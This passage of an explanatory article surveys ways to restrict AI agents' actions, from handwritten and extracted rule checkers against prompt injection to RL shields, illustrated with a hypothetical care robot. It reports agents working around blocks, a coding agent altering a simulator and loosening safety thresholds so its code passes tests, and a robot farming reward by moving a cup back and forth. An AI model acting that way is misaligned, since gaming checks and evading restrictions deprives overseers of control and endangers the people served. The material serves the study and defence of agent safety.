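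It would also block an email containing only the number 24, because it tracks what the agent has read and not what the message reveals. The hospital could avoid this with a tool that returns the lunch count without showing the agent the patient list.

### Who writes the rules?

Programmers can write the rules by hand. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a preset action or make the model reconsider.

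Researchers tested handwritten rules on three kinds of agent. Given 750 requests for risky code, the first agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts (79%). Most of the misses were in two categories where the programs did not contain the flaw the rules were written to detect. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91% of attempts. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let those run.

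The second agent controlled a simulated household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category. With rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The third agent, a self-driving system, complied with the law in all eight test scenarios. Each rule check took a few milliseconds. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the kinds of risk that the tests covered, so the results don't show what would happen with a hazard that nobody had described.

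Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did less well. They stopped 87% of the risky code, caught 71% of the robot's dangerous actions and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One rule meant to prevent dangerous pouring banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant.

Organisations often have written policies already. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, use GPT-4o to extract rules from documents such as the EU AI Act and company handbooks, and translate them into temporal logic. The extracted rules may be wrong or differ in importance, so each has a learned weight. The system compares taking an action with not taking it, and gives each option a probability in proportion to

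exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies).

Deleting a record might break the rule "do not delete without confirmation", with a weight of 2, but satisfy "delete records on request", with a weight of 3. Deletion then gets a probability of e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73%, and the system permits it unless the designer has set a strict threshold. A rule with a finite weight can be outweighed, just as a penalty can. Infinite weights would make every rule absolute, but Chen and colleagues warn that this can cause many false alarms.

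The system correctly judged about 91% of recorded runs from six web environments. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe runs and identified 90.1% of the broken rules. It did less well when advising an agent during a task. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so almost half still broke a rule. This measure excludes unfinished tasks, so it doesn't show how much useful work the system prevented.

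Shi and colleagues have a language model write new rules for each task. It writes the first policy from the user's request alone, before the agent reads any outside text, and may revise the policy as results come in. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P permits. A logic solver checks whether the revised policy P′ satisfies

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A revision that permits nothing new takes effect automatically. Any other revision needs approval, as 6% did. A planted instruction may mislead the model that writes the policy, but it cannot expand the agent's permissions unless somebody approves the change.

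In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions, this approach cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. These figures assume a careless user who approves every expansion. With careful human review, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

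*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that this method leaves the agent's text answers unchecked, and that its guarantee holds only if the policies are correct and complete. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) covers more of the process, with checks on the user's intent, tool preparation, generated code and the final response.

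### How much does one permitted tool contain?

Even a narrow rule can permit an enormous number of actions. With one permitted recipient and a message of 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible emails, and the caterer rule does not distinguish between them.

A command line or a tool that runs Python code is broader still, because its single argument can be a program that reads files, deletes them or contacts other computers. Permitting this one tool may therefore permit almost everything the other rules forbid. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, compare it with a payment tool, where the recipient and the amount are separate arguments that a rule can limit. The checker would have to analyse an arbitrary program to find out what it will do. They removed the general Python tool for every agent in their tests on long tasks and required their policies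 to specify which commands the terminal could run.

Wang and colleagues let their agent run Python, and their rules searched each program for signs of danger, such as a command to remove files. Some of the rules written by o1 recognised only the sensitive files named in their examples. Narrow tools remove the need to guess whether a program is dangerous. For agents that need a command line, *Agentao* (2026) uses two layers. The first allows a call, blocks it or asks the user, and the second separately restricts access to the shell and the file system.

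The size of the permitted set also matters because agents try again after a block. In Shi and colleagues' system, a blocked agent receives an error message suggesting that it use other tools or arguments. On long tasks, Tiffany and colleagues' agents resolved 84% of blocks within one retry. Retrying is useful when the first call was just clumsy, but an agent with a broad tool may reach the forbidden result another way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that its models had mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

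### Restricting the whole plan

A plan can break a rule even if each of its calls obeys it. *Trident* gives the example of several payments that each stay under a limit but together exceed it. Tiffany and colleagues therefore write policies as permitted sequences of calls, in which later arguments can depend on earlier results. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first read the list of transactions. It may then pay only a sender on that list, and only the amount received from that sender.

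They tested these policies by assuming that an attacker had complete control of the agent and checking whether any permitted sequence would achieve the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83% to 87% for a simple list of permitted tools. On a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools, they ruled out 65%, compared with 32% for the list.

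Agents with a policy completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without one. Some failures came from small mismatches, such as a rule that specified "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". On the longer tasks, the average time rose from 548 to 679 seconds, mainly because a model had to write the policy first.

More than four fifths of the attacks that remained possible depended on meaning, usually the content of a file or message that the agent was supposed to write. A policy can require exactly one report in the right folder without ensuring that the report is true. Tiffany and colleagues can have another language model compare a summary with its source, but they count this check as defeated in their security tests because planted text could deceive that model too.

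A stricter approach fixes the whole plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. CaMeL, a 2025 system, does this by having a model write the plan as a program. *Trident* compares CaMeL with other defences on AgentDojo and on ReplanInject, a new set of 45 tasks in which the next step usually depends on outside text. One task is to do whatever a caterer's email asks. All the agents in the table used GPT-4.1, and the attack figures assume the user approves every request.

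| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attacks | AgentDojo: successful attacks | ReplanInject: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 34.1% | 20.2% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 4.6% | 35.4% |
| Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but rarely finished a task whose plan depended on an email. Progent kept the agent more useful, but outside text can influence its policy revisions. When every revision was approved, 7% to 42% of the attacks in the ReplanInject benchmark succeeded, depending on the model. Trident did best on ReplanInject in this comparison, although its designers also created the benchmark. When every request was approved, 4.1% of the attacks on Trident succeeded. None succeeded when a reviewer rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, but real users will sometimes miss one.

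For some requests, no rule can correctly define the permitted actions. For example, if the user tells the agent to do whatever an email asks, and an attacker has added a sentence to the email, no policy can always distinguish what the user wanted from what the attacker wanted.

### A rule the model has to learn

In all these systems, software outside the model checks the action. *VAM*, short for "verbalized action masking", instead puts the permitted set into the model's instructions. The February 2026 paper uses chess. Each prompt describes a position and lists the legal moves, along with a possibly shorter list of allowed moves. The model must answer with one move from the allowed list. During training,

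reward = the move's score from a chess engine, if the move is on the list
reward = a fixed penalty, if it is not.

An answer that breaks the rule also ends the attempt.

To make the model explore, the training program can forbid moves the model has already tried. The model gives eight answers to each prompt, and they may all be the same few moves. If none is the engine's best move, the program removes those moves from the permitted list and prompts the model again, for up to four rounds.

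The method was tested on two Qwen2.5 language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 10,000 new puzzles, each solved more than a copy trained with the same rewards but without the shrinking lists. The smaller model trained with the lists also beat the larger one trained without them. Both models trained with the lists also chose better moves in full games against a weakened chess engine. Training on positions from such games helped more with full games, while training on a fixed collection of positions helped more with puzzles. None of these results measure how often the models choose a move outside the list.

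The list doesn't change the model's logits, so the model can still choose a forbidden move, and the penalty only makes that choice less likely in future. In the full games, the test program enforced legality by giving the model up to three attempts to produce a legal move and counting the game as lost if none was legal.

In chess, a designer could enforce the list of permitted moves with a token mask, because each move is a short string with exactly one meaning. The instruction "do not reveal a diagnosis" cannot be translated into a list of strings like this. The hospital can train its assistant to follow the instruction or have another model judge each message, but either model can make mistakes.

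## How can permitted actions still defeat the intended value?

An agent can obey every rule and still harm the people the rules were meant to protect. Suppose a care robot works in the flat of an older patient who lives alone. It earns 1 point for each object it puts away, and it can also carry things, talk to the patient and phone for help. Its designers forbid it to touch medicines or block the exit. A shield enforces both rules without error, so any harm comes from the rules or the reward, not from a faulty sensor or a wrong abstraction.

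### Waiting while the patient lies on the floor

The patient falls and cannot get up. The robot is still permitted to wait or carry on tidying, because neither involves touching medicines or blocking the exit. In a similar case imagined in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a neighbour finds a woman called Rose on the floor some time after a fall, and a paramedic notices her robot moving about between the living area and the kitchen. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) notes that about one in three people over 65 fall each year, and that those who spend longer on the floor face a higher risk of complications and death.

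The designers could add the duty "if the patient has fallen, eventually call for help". This is a liveness property, so a shield cannot enforce it exactly by blocking actions. A shield that never forces the call lets the robot wait for ever, but one that forces it after a set time may override a robot that was about to call anyway.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, enforce such duties by changing the probabilities of actions as well as removing some. Their shield counts how often the agent has passed up a chance to take a required action. It adds γ times that count to the action's probability, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose that while the patient is on the floor, the robot's policy calls with probability 0.02 at each step and otherwise waits. With γ = 0.1, after n missed chances,

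probability of calling = (0.02 + 0.1n) / (1 + 0.1n).

With the shield, the probability that the robot calls at its next chance is 11% after one missed chance and 51% after ten. The probability that it calls within its first ten chances is about 98%, compared with 18% without the shield. With γ = 0.01, the shield raises that probability to only 47%.

The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a small threshold. With a threshold of 0.01 and γ = 0.1, it removes waiting after 970 missed chances, which imposes a very late deadline. Anand and colleagues prove that the agent fulfils its duty for any positive γ, and that a small enough γ barely changes its behaviour over any fixed period. A small γ suits a robot that should visit its charging station now and then, but helping a patient on the floor requires a large γ or an explicit deadline.

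### What a deadline requires

A deadline, such as "call within two minutes of a fall", turns a duty to act into a safety property, which a shield can enforce if its state includes a timer.

Suppose each step lasts ten seconds, so the robot has 12 steps. Like the robot in *From Companion to Guardian*, it checks on the patient before it contacts anyone outside. It needs four steps to reach the patient, three to ask if they are all right and wait for an answer, and one to phone. That leaves four steps in which it may keep tidying. After that, the shield permits only going to the patient, so the permitted set works as a command.

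The deadline also restricts the robot before any fall happens. The patient could fall at any moment, and asking and phoning take four steps, so the robot must always stay within eight steps of the patient. If the rubbish bins are ten steps away, it can never take the rubbish out while the patient is alone. The designers could let it phone from anywhere without checking first, but then it would call an ambulance for a patient who was looking for something under the bed. If the phone line is down until the deadline has passed, the robot needs a contrary-to-duty obligation to call as soon as it can.

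Rewards don't avoid the problem of omission. A robot that earns points only for tidying has no reason to call for help either. The designers could offer 50 points for each call after a fall, but that would give the robot an incentive to leave a shoe where the patient might trip. The deadline creates no such incentive, because a fall earns the robot no points and interrupts its tidying.

### Three chairs in the passage

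The passage to the front door is 150 centimetres wide, and the patient needs 80 centimetres to get through with a walking frame. Each chair takes up 35 centimetres. The designers' exit rule forbids the robot to put down a chair only if that chair, by itself, would leave less than 80 centimetres clear. A single chair leaves 115 centimetres, so the robot may put it down. It may put down a second and a third for the same reason, and three chairs side by side leave only 45 centimetres.

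The check fails because it ignores the chairs already there. If the state records how many chairs are in the passage, the shield can permit another only if at least 80 centimetres would remain. Two chairs leave exactly 80, so the shield blocks the third. The repaired rule is still short, and anyone can check whether the robot follows it by measuring the gap.

How many states the repair adds depends on what each state has to record. Suppose the flat has six chairs, each of which could stand in any of 20 places. Recording every chair's position would multiply the number of states by 20⁶, or 64 million. Recording only the number of chairs in the passage (zero, one or two) would multiply it by three.

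A designer who doesn't know which total to keep could store the most recent states instead. Cano and colleagues prove that any rule about the last k + 1 states becomes an ordinary safety rule once the shield's state includes all of them. If the original model has 40 states, each recording the robot's position and whether it is carrying a chair, the last three states give 64,000 combinations and the last ten give about 10¹⁶. Even with ten states, the shield would have no record of a chair that the robot put down eleven steps ago. A short history is enough to enforce a limit on acceleration, but keeping track of chairs that arrive on different days requires a running total.

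A running total can also be wrong. If a visitor adds a chair, a counter that records only the robot's own moves will be one too low. Two robots with separate counters could each place two chairs and leave 10 centimetres of the exit clear. The designers therefore have to know which quantity accumulates and who or what can change it. They would need the same information to penalise blocking the exit.

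### The walking frame that no label mentions

The robot next puts the patient's walking frame in a cupboard. It earns a point and breaks neither rule, because the shield's labels record medicines and exits but not whether the patient can reach what they need. The labels are correct, so better sensors would not help. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) points out that side effects like this are harder to define than a clear failure state, such as hitting an obstacle.

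Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when an agent's reward leaves out something that people value. They describe the world by a list of attributes, each of which people want more of, and assume that:

- resources are limited, so the agent can't keep raising one attribute without eventually lowering another
- each attribute has a minimum
- the reward never changes, rises with the attributes it includes, and leaves out at least one
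- the agent eventually pushes the reward as high as it can go.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" first proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

This may not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem adds the condition that, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under this condition, optimising the incomplete reward eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. The condition is also necessary for a guarantee this general.

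In the flat, let t be the change in tidiness since the robot arrived and r the change in how easily the patient can reach things. Suppose that t + r can be at most 1, because the robot's work makes some improvement possible but an object in a cupboard is out of reach. Let the patient's utility be

U = −e^(−t) − e^(−r).

Each further improvement then matters less, and each further loss matters more. Utility was −2 when the robot arrived, and the best it could achieve is −1.21, with t = r = 0.5. But the robot's reward counts only t:

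| Minimum possible r | Final t | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.37 |
| −1 | 2 | −2.85 |
| −3 | 4 | −20.1 |
| −5 | 6 | −148.4 |

### Does the theorem apply to a permitted set?

The theorem is about rewards, but it also applies to a shielded agent if the permitted actions satisfy its assumptions. The rules about medicines and exits don't stop the robot from trading reach for tidiness, so they leave the table unchanged. A rule that the walking frame must stay within a metre of the patient could raise the minimum of r, perhaps from −5 to −1. A permitted set can therefore limit the damage from an incomplete reward, but only if it protects the attribute that the reward omits.

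The first row of the table shows the best case for such a rule. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent keeps every omitted attribute constant, and its reward equals true utility with those attributes held fixed, then any gain in reward is an equal gain in utility. Requiring the agent to keep them constant amounts to limiting it to a permitted set of actions. They warn that meeting this requirement is hard because the omitted attributes are probably numerous and unknown. Designers who knew that the patient's reach mattered could have included it in the reward.

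The assumptions also limit what the theorem implies for real robots. Putting away a dirty cup may make the flat tidier without making the patient worse off. A robot that is bad at tidying, or whose owners revise its reward every week, may never get near the bottom rows of the table. And it is the tidying reward, not the shield, that leads the robot to put the walking frame in the cupboard, and it would do so even without a shield.

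A reward that includes everything people value can still defeat the intended value if its weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers rewards that rise with each thing people value but trade those things off differently from people. In one example, a restaurant agent is trained to care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some rewards of this kind lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The result shows that such rewards exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

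In the flat, any combination with t + r = 1, including t = 6 and r = −5, is the best outcome under some reward that rises with both t and r. Bans can remove the extremes. If the shield keeps both t and r from falling below 0, no reward of this kind can lead to an outcome worse than −1.37, however badly it weights the two. The designers then need to know which attributes matter and how low each may fall, but not the exact rate at which the patient would trade one for the other.

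### A bad reward behind a good rule

The robot can also collect points without making the flat any tidier, by taking a cup out of the cupboard and putting it back. Neither rule forbids this. If it takes two ten-second steps, the robot earns 180 points an hour, far more than a day of real tidying would earn in a small flat. If the designers ban taking things out of cupboards, the robot can no longer fetch the patient a cup, but it can still knock objects off the table and put those away.

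*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more dangerous example. A capable coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and changes the simulator to let its code pass. Designers can rule out any single failure like this once they have identified it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to list in advance.

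They also prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe reward must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(v, w)

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The lowest acceptable value is v, and w is roughly the value that results from optimising an arbitrary reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ. With p = 1 in a million, v = 0.5 and w = 0.01, a safe reward needs at least 2.3 million bits, which would fit in a small file. Marklund and colleagues expect the number to be vastly larger in practice, because they estimate that describing even one outcome might take terabytes.

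The bound does not carry over directly to a well-designed permitted set. Its proof assumes that whether the agent can reach an outcome is independent of how good that outcome is, but designers remove actions that lead to bad outcomes. The set therefore provides some of the information that the reward lacks.

A railway junction described by Cross and colleagues shows how much a single ban can achieve. Two trains approach, and an agent can send each one straight on or make it turn, but they crash if both turn.

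| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| First train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent values three of the four settings correctly but still chooses the one that causes a crash. If that setting is removed, it chooses the best of the remaining three. Ten switches would give 1,024 settings, and training that got only one wrong could still produce a disaster. A rule such as "never route two trains onto the same stretch of track" covers every collision of that kind, and a signalling engineer can read it without studying how the agent learned.

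*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* emphasises that a shield's specification is independent of the agent's learning objective. The care robot's designers can therefore correct the tidying reward without changing the medicine rule. They can also keep the reward simpler by leaving medicines out of it, because the shield enforces that rule anyway. But this independence also means that the shield cannot detect a bad reward, so it allows the trick with the cup like any other permitted action.

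Designers can also limit how hard the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an agent with very little information about people's preferences can still do better than one with none, provided its behaviour is kept close enough to a harmless default. A permitted set alone doesn't do this, because the robot still looks for the highest-scoring permitted action. Staying close to a default would make the trick with the cup less likely, but would also limit how useful the robot could become.

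### When the rule forbids the rescue

A permitted set can also be too small. Suppose the patient has an asthma attack and the inhaler is on a high shelf. The designers banned the robot from touching medicines to protect the patient's health, but the ban now stops it from handing over the inhaler. Similarly, if the patient collapses in the passage, the robot may have to break the rule against blocking the exit to reach them. If it must also check on them by a deadline, it may have no permitted action.

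Even a well-specified rule can be too strict about risk. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a delivery drone flies past buildings in wind that has a 5% chance of blowing it off course in each cell. A zero-risk shield sent it the long way round a building. Shields that tolerated a 3% or 5% risk of a crash within 20 steps let it fly between the buildings. With these shields, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. According to the article, a restrictive shield can also keep an agent from exploring thoroughly enough to find the best policy, and experience of unsafe states can help it understand its task.

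One remedy is to start with a strict shield and relax it. Heck and colleagues do this by adding choices from a log as long as the total risk stays within the limit. This works when the shield is overcautious about a risk that the rule correctly describes. It would not help with the inhaler, because the method would still count handing it over as a violation of the rule against touching any medicine.

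The designers could instead write an exception, such as "do not touch medicines, unless the patient asks for them". A confused patient might then ask for a second dose of heart tablets, which the rule would allow. "Unless the patient asks for the inhaler" is safer, but it doesn't cover an adrenaline pen, or a patient who is too breathless to speak. Each exception makes the rule longer and harder to check, which weakens one of the main arguments for using a rule.

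A reward would need the same exceptions as the written rule. A fixed penalty for touching medicines would also discourage the robot from fetching the inhaler, unless another reward outweighed it. But the patient's family or a nurse can read the written rule before the robot arrives, and one of them might ask about the inhaler.

After the robot arrives, the type of shield affects how easy the mistake is to discover. A post-posed shield can log every action it blocks, including any attempt to fetch the inhaler. With a preemptive shield, the robot never proposes that action, so the log records only that it waited.
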